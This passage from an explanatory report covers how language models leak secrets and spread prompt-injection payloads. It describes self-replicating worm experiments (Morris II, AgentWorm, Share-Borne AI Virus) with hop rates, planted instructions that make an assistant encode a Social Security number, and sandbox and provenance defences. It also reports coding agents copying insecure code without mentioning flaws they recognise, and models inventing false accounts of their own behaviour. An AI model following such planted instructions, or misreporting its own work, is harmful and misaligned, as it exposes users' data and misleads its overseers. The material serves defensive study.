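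Surprisingly, telling a model more forcefully to protect a number can make the number easier to recover. For Opus, the decoder guessed 5% of digits correctly when the secrecy instruction was one short line and 64% when it was a long, formal policy. GPT-5.4 showed a similar rise, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording. Part of the rise may come from the decoder, which the researchers had trained on only one of the instructions. A score of 5% is worse than random guessing, which suggests that the decoder was poorly suited to the short instruction. However, the models also suppressed the secret very little under casual wordings, and that measurement doesn't depend on the decoder.

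Suppression of the number doesn't explain all the leakage. In a separate test, Fairoze and colleagues gave six of the models a one-digit secret, had them answer 178 real user requests, and deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder based on the meaning of the remaining text still identified Opus's secret 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, answer length was the best clue. These tests used only outputs, so they don't show whether suppression of the number is related to the copy suppression heads in GPT-2.

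### Which secrets are at risk

The method works only under two conditions. The attacker must know the secret's length, because the decoder always produces a fixed number of digits. The instructions must also name the protected value, because a general request to be discreet gives the model no specific value to avoid. The API key in the coding assistant's settings file often fails the second condition, because nobody has told the assistant to guard that string.

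Length protects the key even better. With eight-digit secrets, the decoder got at most 41% of the digits right. If the errors at each position were independent, it would recover the whole number at most about once in 1,250 tries (0.41^8), which is far better than chance. An API key of 40 letters and digits would be much harder to recover, and a short PIN would be easier.

A crowded context also seems to help keep secrets hidden. In the test with other numbers present, the decoder recovered four-digit secrets from Opus and Gemini only 0.3% to 2.3% of the time. This is at least 30 times better than chance but far below 82%, although some of the difference may come from the method.

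Fairoze and colleagues also tried to detect personal facts. They gave Opus random selections of facts about one fictional user and asked it to write everyday texts, such as an email explaining changes in productivity at work. One email repeated that the user had taken four days of leave to attend court, which is ordinary copying. It never mentioned that the user had read two books on adoption, yet a decoder trained on Opus's writing could detect that this fact had been in the context. Across 15 facts, the decoder's rate of correct detections exceeded its rate of false alarms by 32 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a model that only looked for repeated facts. The test covered a single user profile, so it is unclear how well this would work for other people.

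In their last experiment, the secret was a nine-digit Social Security number in a personal assistant's files. The researchers planted an instruction for the assistant to express each digit through a harmless-looking feature of its reply. They recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. This is much closer to copying than the other experiments, because the assistant deliberately carries the digits into its output in another form. Gemini never wrote the number in plain text while working out what to do, but Opus did in 69 of its 70 trials, so a simple filter should catch most of Opus's leaks.

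### Secret words that shape a story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word, such as "violin", and asked it to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at the word. A model, usually the same one, then read two stories written with different secret words and chose which story went with a given word. Random guesses would be right half the time.

The secret word never appeared in any story. The table shows how often the reader was right, first when the writer had to keep the word secret, and then when it also had to avoid everything associated with the word:

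| Writer | Keep it secret | Avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

A score far below 50% also reveals the secret. If the reader is wrong 91% of the time, anyone who knows this can be right 91% of the time by choosing the other story. When Opus had to avoid all associations with "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast.

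When told to avoid associations, Sonnet set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret was. But when the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. Someone who had read the other stories could have guessed the word from the missing lighthouse.

Only some of this leakage is copying. With "lighthouse" as an ordinary secret, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. That story copies the meaning of the word without its tokens, as concept induction heads do when a model translates. Holtzman and West didn't look inside the models, however, to see which heads were involved. The story about the angry driver copies neither the word nor its meaning, because the secret influenced it only by ruling things out. A filter for exact matches would miss both stories, and a filter for related ideas would probably miss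 the second.

Secrecy instructions had a different effect here than in the experiments with numbers. When Holtzman and West only told the models "your word is" and gave the word, four of the five wrote stories that the reader matched almost perfectly. Asking for secrecy lowered the match rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet. The likely reason is that models treat a word in the prompt as a suggested theme, while a number has little effect on a random list until someone tells the model to protect it.

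Short jokes leaked nothing. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, and a fixed answer can't carry information about a secret. The test also detected no leaks from the smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion reached 84%.

A decoy helped hide the secret, much as a fake prompt had helped Liang and colleagues. When Llama was told to concentrate on a second word, the reader could no longer match the real secret to its story, but could match the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy helped less with Opus and DeepSeek, and didn't help with Sonnet.

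All the secrets were single words in very short prompts. Holtzman and West suggest that a longer prompt might hide a secret among other influences. The coding assistant also has less freedom than a model writing a story, since its program has to do what the user asked for. But these results make it hard to claim that a secret is safe just because it never appears in the output.

### Who does the copying in software work

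People and tools, as well as models, copy secrets in everyday programming. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scanned public commits (saved changes to a project) on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 2025, 3.2% of commits made with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

This doesn't show that the model copied the secrets. The developer may have pasted in a key and asked Claude to write code around it. The two groups of commits may also differ in other ways. If commits made with Claude were about twice as long as average, and every added line were equally likely to contain a secret, they would leak about twice as often because of their length alone. People who use Claude Code may also build more programs that connect to paid services and need keys. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool,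 since developers decide what to accept and publish.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software, and 2,117 of them still worked. People seem to do more of the copying here, since popular setup guides tell users to put their keys directly into these files.

Tools such as agent skills can bring secrets into the context. A skill is a package of written instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found 520 that exposed credentials. They judged 437 of these to be careless and 83 malicious.

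Most of the problems in the careless skills, 1,007 out of 1,371, came from debugging output. Programmers often make a program print its internal values during testing, and some forget to remove the print statements before publishing. On an ordinary computer, the output may do no harm. An agent's software, however, adds whatever a skill prints to the model's context. If a skill prints a login token, that copies the token into the context, and the model may copy it again if someone asks what the output said.

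Chen and colleagues also ran suspicious skills with fake credentials, using Claude Code as the agent. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 behaved normally in ordinary use but exposed credentials when they processed content containing a hostile instruction. These are the cases where the model is most likely to have done the copying, although the researchers monitored the whole system, not just the model.

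In 107 skills, the credentials were written directly into the code or its documentation. About 72% of these cases had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages, and Chen and colleagues conclude that coding assistants may spread the habit. But they don't give the share for skills without such credentials, so the 72% may only reflect how common AI assistance is on the marketplace. More than 50 independent copies of the projects still contained the credentials after developers removed them from the originals.

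Agents sometimes publish private material without copying it token by token. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that coding agents posted more than 13,000 such screenshots to public GitHub pages. An agent can upload an image with a single command, so the attention heads that copy text need not be involved in moving its contents.

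### The saved approvals in Claude Code

A case that came to light in November 2026 involved a person, a tool and probably a model. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". The security company Apiiro found that this answer could expose passwords, in four steps:

1. Claude or the developer writes a command that contains a password.
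2. The developer approves it permanently.
3. Claude Code saves the whole command, with the password, in a settings file in the project's folder.
4. The file becomes part of a public project on GitHub.

Accounts differ on who performs the first step. In the example in KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), Claude takes the password from the project's configuration and proposes the command. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes a report that developers typed the passwords themselves. Both probably happened. The last step could vary too. Normally a developer publishes the project, but Le Fil IA's *Claude Code expose des secrets via sa fonction « Ne plus demander »* (2026), a machine-written summary of another article, reports that in some cases Claude Code itself committed the file.

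In the third step, the tool alone did the copying, which turned a temporary password into a stored one. KIberblick reports that Apiiro reproduced the problem with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and that Claude Code was the only one of 16 coding agents to save full commands this way by default. Passwords build up as the file grows. About one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes.

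Apiiro checked 104,185 public copies of the file and found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of them, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Another 1,160 were in older versions of projects, shared settings and saved conversations with agents, for a total of 2,539. (InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the settings files, but the total adds up only if 1,122 is the number of files.) Apiiro didn't try the credentials, so some may no longer work.

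The problem wasn't entirely new. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) had described a scan of about 46,500 published software packages in April. Of the 428 settings files in them, 33 contained working credentials.

The tool could remove the password from a database command before it saves the approval. IT Post reports that the head of Claude Code said Anthropic was considering a feature like this. Making the model copy less would be a poor solution, because the user needs Claude to put the password into the command.

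## Instructions and insecure code that spread by being copied

A planted instruction can keep doing harm after an assistant reads it, because the assistant may write it into a file or message that other assistants will read. Such an instruction is a *payload*, meaning harmful content in a model's input whose effect depends on the model copying it into its output. Insecure code can spread in a similar way without an attacker, if a coding assistant uses a flawed function as the template for a new one.

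### Acting on an instruction and reproducing it

A model can act on a planted instruction, for example by deleting a file, and it can reproduce the instruction where another model will read it. Only reproducing it is copying from context. Either can happen without the other:

| What the assistant does | Acts on the instruction | Copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the file and passes nothing on | Yes | No |
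| Quotes the instruction in a summary, to warn the user | No | Yes |
| Repeats the instruction because the instruction asks for this | Yes | Yes |
| Forwards the whole document with one command | Perhaps | No, a tool does |

Self-replicating prompts usually contain a request to repeat them. A model that complies copies the prompt for the same reason it quotes a contract for a user, which is that its context contains a request to do so. The mistake is following instructions from an untrusted source, and copying is only how the model carries them out. A defender could try to make the model ignore the request or to interfere with the copying. If a tool transfers the document, however, reducing the model's own copying would make no difference, as with the screenshots that coding agents uploaded to GitHub.

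### The first demonstrations

Researchers first showed self-replicating prompts in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, Morris II, which used email assistants. These assistants stored incoming messages and retrieved some of them when drafting replies. A planted message could therefore enter the model's context, and the model could copy it into an outgoing email along with private details from other messages.

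The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five of the emails the model wrote compromised a new assistant. The recipient didn't have to click on anything, but the assistant had to store the message, retrieve it and use it. The experiment showed that such a prompt could work in a laboratory, but nobody had observed one spreading through public email.

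In the same year, Lee and Tiwari showed prompts passing directly between connected agents, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) recounts. Some later work uses "worm" differently. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), an agent breaks into other machines on an isolated network and installs its own program there. This worm spreads by ordinary file copying, which doesn't require a model to copy from its context.

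### How far the payloads travelled in 2026

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that reads its own settings files at the start of every session. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the payload in its settings, ran the harmful command after a restart, and passed the payload on. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

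They also ran 90 chains to see how many times in a row the payload could reach a new agent. Each successful transfer is a *hop*, and the test stopped at five:

| How the payload moved | Average hops | Success per hop | Chance of five in a row at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fetched it from a web page | 4.1 | 86% | 47% |
| A tool installed it with an agent skill | 4.8 | 96% | 82% |
| The model wrote it out in a message | 3.0 | 74% | 22% |

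The last column is calculated from the per-hop rates, assuming that hops are independent. Payloads travelled furthest when the model had to copy least. On the first two routes, the model only had to pass on a link or the name of a skill, and a tool then delivered an exact copy.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the shorter chains on the third route, direct messages, to a loss of meaning. As one model after another rewrote the payload, its directions became vaguer, and an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer. Single trials with Minimax-M2.5, the default model, support this explanation. Direct messages were the most effective route at the first step, succeeding 96% of the time, compared with 91% for skills and 66% for web pages. They became the least effective only over several hops.

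A paraphrased instruction can still work, but it seems to lose its effect gradually, at a rate that may depend on the instruction. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report that some payloads kept more of their effect through summarizing and paraphrasing than others, although their exact wording was still easily lost. They reached three hops in each of three agent frameworks, and also in a chain that crossed from one framework to another. They don't name the frameworks because the makers are still fixing the problem. They report no longer chains and don't say how many trials they ran, so it isn't known whether three hops is the limit.

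### What isolation stopped

Agents can pass on a payload without running its commands. When Zhang and colleagues blocked those commands, none of them ran, but agents still saved the payload in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the block. The researchers call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Even without the block, Kimi-K2.5 passed the payload on more often (55%) than it ran the command (48%).

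They then ran the agents' tools in a sandbox, a closed environment that discards all changes when the session ends. This stopped the attack completely, because the payload never reached the real settings file. Warnings in the agents' instructions helped much less. The most specific ones lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. But none of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read had the sandbox turned on.

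The sandbox result applies to payloads that spread from a saved file. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent passed the payload on in a fresh conversation, where a discarded file could have no effect. A model might still copy a payload from one message into its next reply. Zha and Wang's results in one framework are consistent with this. Agents that couldn't write files no longer kept the payload, but it could still spread through messages. Agents that couldn't send messages kept the payload but didn't spread it. Preventing both required blocking file writes and messages together, which also stopped the agents from doing useful work.

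Zha and Wang propose tracking where text comes from instead. Their software marks files that contain outside text or anything the model wrote after reading it. An agent may not load a marked file into its context while it can still send messages or take other risky actions. This stopped every attack they demonstrated in that framework. They also prove that no payload can spread through files under these rules if the software catches every such read and never loses a mark.

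### Payloads in files that people share

The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* each worked for one person, had a private memory and could not contact each other. Payloads could spread only when people exchanged reports, notes or code. The simulations covered 36 workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants each. One file contained a planted goal, which ranged from preferring a brand of cola to running the attacker's software repeatedly.

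| Model | Reached two hops | Reached four hops | Estimated chance that a chain continues after each hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 67% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93% | 76% | 98% |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants, chains reached eight hops. Most of DeepSeek's chains in the smaller simulations stopped only because the simulation ended. Chains with GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi often died out before the end.

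Assistants adopted the planted goal more reliably than they copied it into new files. Depending on the model, assistants that read a file containing the goal adopted it between 69% and 100% of the time. When assistants that had adopted the goal wrote new files, 69% of the files repeated it, and 55% repeated the instruction for passing it on word for word. Both figures were about half as high for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi. The meaning of the planted text also lasted better than its wording. In the DeepSeek simulations, 98% of assistants adopted the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instruction to spread it.

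These chains would probably have been shorter if the models had done all the copying themselves. In the main version of the experiment, the assistants sent their new files to an outside service, which inserted a fresh copy of the payload. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that the assistant still replicates the attack, since it has to include the goal and the instruction in its draft before the service completes them. That fairly describes how a chain continues, but the service also removes errors that would otherwise build up from hop to hop, so the eight hops don't measure how faithfully models copy. When assistants had to copy the payload themselves, it degraded with every hop. Blocking connections to unapproved services forces them to copy it this way.

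A payload can also reach many readers in few hops. In a DeepSeek simulation, one file that an assistant wrote passed the goal directly to 14 others over 41 time steps. Counting those reached indirectly, the file accounted for 22 of the 30 assistants affected. The model had to reproduce the payload only once to reach all 14 direct readers. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't help for long if such a file is still circulating.

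All these rates are for payloads that researchers had improved through repeated trials. This took 4,002 test runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. Researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about one chain in five was reaching a second assistant. A casual attempt would presumably do worse. However, *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI that self-replicating instructions emerged during its adversarial training, though OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools.

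A payload can't spread by being copied if the first agent rejects it. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tested whether ideologies that had spread among coding agents could also pass along a chain of agents through the files they wrote. Some did, although nobody had designed them to spread through files. Two others, about AI supremacy and German dominance, didn't take hold even in the first agent, apparently because OpenClaw's default personality file made it more wary.

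### Insecure code as a template

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents reproduce flaws in existing code, even though the code contains no request to copy it. The researchers gave agents the same programming task in two versions of a project, one where the surrounding code was secure and one where it was insecure.

In the first set of 96 tasks, the agent had to write a new web application in a project that already contained up to five others. The existing applications worked correctly in both versions, and the new one didn't depend on them. Sun and colleagues counted the new application as a success if it passed all its functional tests and withstood a set of real attacks. They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, and also had each model write the same applications in a project with no existing ones.

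The second set consisted of 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. Sun and colleagues removed code where programmers had once made a memory-safety error, a mistake that lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. The agent had to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safeguard in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. A solution succeeded if the project compiled and didn't crash on an input known to trigger the old error. They also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on this set.

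| Comparison | Average change in success rate | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications: insecure examples instead of none | −3.4 points | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Web applications: secure examples instead of none | +4.4 points | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| Web applications: insecure examples instead of secure ones | −7.8 points | Up to −12.5 |
| C/C++: insecure examples instead of secure ones | −35.4 points | −25.0 to −49.0 |

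The 3.4-point result compares insecure code with no examples, while the 35.4-point result compares it with secure code. Measured against secure code, the first effect is 7.8 points. The 35.4-point C/C++ effect is still more than four times as large, probably because those agents had to read the surrounding code to complete the task. GPT-5.6 Sol was affected most, falling from 91% to 42%.

The larger figure also comes from tasks that favour copying. Sun and colleagues chose places where the project contained closely similar code, so 35 points is not an estimate for programming in general. The smaller figure, two to five points, is less certain statistically. Each agent wrote 288 web applications per condition, so the difference could be due to chance for any one agent. But it was in the same direction for all three agents, and it was larger with five existing applications than with one.

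### What prompting changed

When the prompt told agents to follow the project's existing style, they copied more of both its secure and insecure practices. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure web applications doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C/C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings grew to 39–55 points, depending on the agent.

A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the harm, but not reliably. In the web tasks, it restored Claude Opus 5's success rate to its level without examples, partly restored GLM 5.3's, and left GPT-5.6 Sol's drop unchanged. Secure examples also helped less with the warning than with the instruction to follow their style. The warning seems to have made agents rely less on all existing code, without helping them separate safe patterns from unsafe ones. Stronger copy suppression had the same weakness in GPT-2.

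A general reminder to follow good security practice raised success rates overall. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every C/C++ trial where the surrounding code was secure, but in only 68% where it was insecure. With either kind of caution, the agents' success rates were still 11 to 32 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure.

### Recognizing a flaw and writing it anyway

The agents could often recognize the flaws in their own code. Sun and colleagues took flawed C/C++ solutions by GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and asked each agent, in separate continuations of the conversation, whether its code contained bugs and why it had written the code that way. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. In 76.5%, they said they had followed other code in the project, which had a similar flaw.

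The agents could usually find the flaw when asked to look for it, so ignorance doesn't explain most cases. But they rarely mentioned it unasked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its flawed solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. A review step after the code is written might therefore catch many flaws, though Sun and colleagues didn't test whether agents would then repair them.

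The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may invent a plausible explanation of its behaviour afterwards. The main evidence for copying is the controlled comparison, in which only the surrounding code changed. Recall from weights alone can't explain the difference in that comparison. The C/C++ projects are public, and GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its reasoning, but it could remember that code equally well in both versions of the project.

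### Imitating a pattern without repeating its words

In one pair of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete a function in OpenSC, a library for smart cards. Another file in the project did nearly the same job. The agent included a check that a value stayed within bounds when that file had one, and left it out when the file didn't.

In the second case, the flaw that spread was a missing line. A filter for exact matches would miss it because there is no text to match. Sun and colleagues could still detect the flaw because they tested whether attacks worked, which doesn't depend on the code's exact wording.

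Another of their experiments shows that this is still copying in a broad sense. The researchers surrounded the web tasks with insecure code whose flaws could not occur in the new application. The security of the agents' work changed only slightly and in different directions, whereas it should have declined if bad code simply made agents careless. When the researchers made the existing applications insecure in just one way, such as how they stored passwords, mostly the same kind of flaw increased in the new code. The output changed to match the earlier text, as the test for copying from context requires.

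Induction heads could produce such an omission. Suppose the secure example runs "find the record, check its length, change the last byte" and the insecure one skips the length check. Once the agent has written the first step, an induction head that matches it raises the logits of whatever came next in the example, which in the insecure project is changing the last byte. An exact match is less likely when the names differ, but concept induction heads might copy the meaning of the next step instead. The model could also infer a convention from several examples and follow it without copying any one of them. The results fit all of these explanations.

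### Do copying heads check what they carry?

The induction circuit has no step that judges content, but this description comes from work on small models and random tokens. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) provides another test, in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, by changing the models' internal activity but not the text of the prompt.

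Ou recorded a model's activity as it prepared to write about one topic, such as quarks, and then added this activity to the residual stream while the model read a request for a haiku about a cellphone. Four models wrote about the injected topic in 99% of cases. When a warning in the prompt named the real topic, they almost never wrote about that topic alone, and some invented an explanation. One reasoned that the user had asked for one topic and then corrected the request to the other, though the user had made no correction. These invented explanations are another reason to be cautious about the coding agents' explanations of their own code.

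Ou then tried the method on two tasks that copying heads are known to perform. In the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, he injected activity from a version in which the right answer was another name, such as "Alice". The name-mover heads still attended to "Mary" at least as strongly as usual, but their output now promoted "Alice". In the other task, the models read 25 random tokens twice while Ou injected activity from a different random sequence. The induction score was 110–112% of normal, yet the models gave 44–57% probability to the token from the injected sequence and almost none to the token from the prompt. Random activity of the same strength cut the induction score to 30% of normal, so a general disturbance doesn't explain the result.

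The name-mover heads evidently copy whatever the residual stream holds at the position they attend to, without comparing it with the text of the prompt. An attention plot would have been misleading, because the heads did attend to the right name.

The result for induction heads is less direct. Ou reports where these heads attended and what the model predicted, but measured the output of individual heads only for the name movers. The injected activity might have changed the prediction without passing through the induction heads.

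The two tasks also don't test whether heads treat harmful text differently, because they only replace one name or random token with another. A better test would compare how strongly the same heads copy instructions in pairs of ordinary prompts that differ only in whether the instruction is harmful. Ou's method also requires direct access to the model's activity, which an attacker who can only plant text doesn't have.

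### Are induction heads the cause?

None of the experiments with worms or insecure code examined a model's internals, so they do not show that induction heads are responsible for the copying. How plausible that explanation is depends on how the content spread.

The case for a role of induction heads is strongest when a model writes out the payload word for word. Judging by the ablations of Bajaj and colleagues, a model probably needs induction heads to copy an instruction exactly. But the heads would only enable the copying, not cause it. All five models that Zhang and colleagues tested could presumably copy a short passage, yet the attack's success rate ranged from 40% to 84%. Much of that difference seems to come from which instructions each model would follow. When a tool moved the payload, induction heads may have copied no more than a link or name.

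Whether induction heads help spread insecure code is an open question, which researchers could test on a model with public weights, such as GPT-OSS-120B. They would run the paired C/C++ tasks with the induction heads removed, and again with the same number of random heads removed from the same layers. Either change might make the model write worse code, so they would measure the gap between its results in secure and insecure surroundings. If the gap narrows only when the induction heads are removed, and the model still solves most tasks in the secure project, those heads help spread the flaws. If the gap remains even though the model can no longer copy exactly, the model is imitating the code through some other mechanism.

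## Code and text reproduced from training

No file in the project contained a licence header, so the one the coding assistant wrote came from its weights. Code models can also reproduce whole functions from training. Researchers have tried to count how often they do, but this is difficult because a model can write the exact text of a training file without having memorized it.

### Counting memorized text

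The usual test for memorization gives a model k tokens of a passage from its training data and has it continue by picking the most likely token each time. The passage is *k-extractable* if the model reproduces the next k tokens exactly. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) ran this test with k = 50 on about 16 million Wikipedia passages from the training data of GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model. The model continued 4,047 of them perfectly, or about one in 4,000.

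The rate depends on how the tester prompts the model and samples its output. Xiong and colleagues report that longer cues draw out more memorized text, partly because they leave fewer plausible continuations. They also cite a finding that sampling tokens at random nearly doubles the risk of a leak, compared with always picking the most likely one. Suppose a memorized function has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, but another continuation is slightly more likely. The standard test, which always picks the most likely token, would miss the function, but someone who sampled 50 times would have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once.

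Predictable text, by contrast, inflates the count. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that many models can count from 1 to 1,000 without having trained on that exact text. Code has many similar cases. After `def get_name(self):`, a model will probably write `return self.name` whether or not it trained on that file.

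A *reference model*, which resembles the tested model but wasn't trained on the passage, can correct for this. The passage counts as memorized only if the tested model reproduces it and the reference model doesn't. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) applied this correction to several sets of functions. In one set of Python functions, the tested model reproduced 1.6% nearly word for word, and the reference model reproduced 1.2%. Only the tested model reproduced the 0.5% that counted as memorized, about a third of the uncorrected figure. (This is slightly more than the difference between the two rates because the reference model reproduced a few functions that the tested model did not.)

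But the correction can also remove text that the model has memorized. Retraining a large model without one passage costs too much, so Meeus and colleagues used less-trained versions of the same models as references. These versions may already have been trained on the same code, or on something very close to it. For example, a model and its reference would probably both reproduce a common licence header, so the correction would exclude it from the count even though both had memorized it. The corrected figure therefore measures what the later training added.

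Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter threshold. They count a string as memorized only when the tested model's loss on it falls below the *lowest* loss that a model ever reaches without training on that string. Suppose that after three passes through the data, the loss on the string is 0.9 for a model trained on it and 1.1 for a model trained without it. By an ordinary reference comparison, the string would already count as memorized. If the model trained without the string later reaches 0.7 just by learning the language better, the string meets the stricter threshold only once the tested model's loss falls below 0.7.

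The way memorization is measured can reverse the order in which strings count as memorized. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on an artificial language and tracked three strings. When they applied one fixed loss threshold to all three, the most frequent string was memorized first. When they compared each string's loss with that of a model that had not seen the string, the most frequent string was memorized last, because the model could learn most of its structure from other strings.

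### How much code models reproduce

Meeus and colleagues took functions of 10 to 50 lines in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go from the training data of four open models. They kept only functions that another model classified as containing logic worth protecting, such as a company's business rules. They then prompted each tested model with a function's first line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had it generate the rest. Across the sets, the models had memorized 0.3–1.0% of functions nearly word for word, beyond what a reference model could reproduce. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 was up to 50% lower than for the 32-billion-parameter version.

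These rates apply to someone who already has the code that comes before the function. A user who only describes a task gives the model a much weaker cue. The selection also excluded routine code, which models reproduce more easily but authors have less reason to protect.

Code can also change its wording and still do the same thing. In one example, a training function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B wrote a function with a completely different structure that handled the cities in almost the same way, and a text comparison scored the two as only 0.26 similar out of 1. Meeus and colleagues call this *functional memorization*. To detect it, they had a coding agent run both functions on about ten inputs:

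functional similarity = inputs on which both functions behave identically / all inputs tested

The function about cities scored 0.8, just enough to count, while the reference model's version scored 0. For OLMo-3-32B, 1.0–3.4% of functions were memorized in this sense without being close textual copies. The range across all four models was 0.3–3.4%. A text comparison missed 92% of the functions that behaved like the originals and flagged many that shared wording with the originals but behaved differently.

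The two kinds of memorization were associated with different kinds of repetition in the training data. Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced closely had an average of 4.8 near-copies there, compared with 0.2 for ordinary functions. Those it reproduced only in behaviour had few near-copies but an average of 83 functions with a similar meaning, compared with 14 for ordinary functions. A model trained on 83 versions of an idea may have learned it much as a programmer would, so "memorization" may not always be the right word.

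Apart from the functions in question, the tested models had also trained on more code than the reference models, so some of the difference may be due to better programming skills. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge this, but they reduced the risk by not telling the models what each function was supposed to do. It would be hard to guess the right values for a list of cities from a function's name.

Running every function takes two to five minutes, so the researchers also tried asking a model to judge whether two functions were equivalent. The best judge found 68% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Only about 2% of the pairs in that test were equivalent, so roughly four in ten of the pairs it flagged would be false positives.

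Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used a test that needs no reference model. They made increasingly large changes to a prompt, all small enough for a person to ignore, and recorded the biggest drop in performance from one step to the next:

sensitivity = largest value of (performance at one level of change − performance at the next level)

If recalling memorized text depends on its exact cue, performance should collapse suddenly when the prompt changes. GPT-4o's ability to complete a Shakespeare poem fell abruptly when its prompt was changed, whereas its performance on a recent BBC text declined gradually.

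The test covered eight open code models and 19 benchmarks. StarCoder had sensitivities of up to 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems that was in its training data, which suggests that the test can detect memorization. Qwen2.5-Coder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. All eight models scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security flaws and their fixes that many researchers suspected the models had memorized.

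Djiré and colleagues note that high sensitivity can also mean that a model understands a problem too poorly to cope with small changes. And low sensitivity doesn't prove understanding, because if a model does badly on the original prompt, its score has little room to fall. The test also measures whether training gave a model an advantage on a benchmark, not how much code it would reproduce for a user. But the two can occur together. Meeus and colleagues mention that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, after finding that leading models reproduced the official solutions almost word for word.

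### Licences, keys and the courts

Many open-source licences require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name and the licence text. If the assistant reproduces a function from training without this notice, the user may break a licence they didn't know about. Training files can also contain API keys, and Meeus and colleagues cite studies that extracted such secrets from code models. Removing a key from the context doesn't prevent a model from reproducing it if the model memorised it in training.

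In the best-known lawsuit over reproduced code, a group of programmers claimed that GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex sometimes write nearly exact copies of their code without the required notices. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids removing or altering copyright information. In 2024, the trial judge dismissed this claim because the programmers had not shown that the tools were likely to produce work identical to theirs, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (2024).

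The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026. Judge Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a plausible risk of harm, but wrote that the tools create new works that never contained a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy. The court declined to consider whether GitHub and OpenAI had removed notices when they prepared the training data, because the programmers had forfeited that argument.

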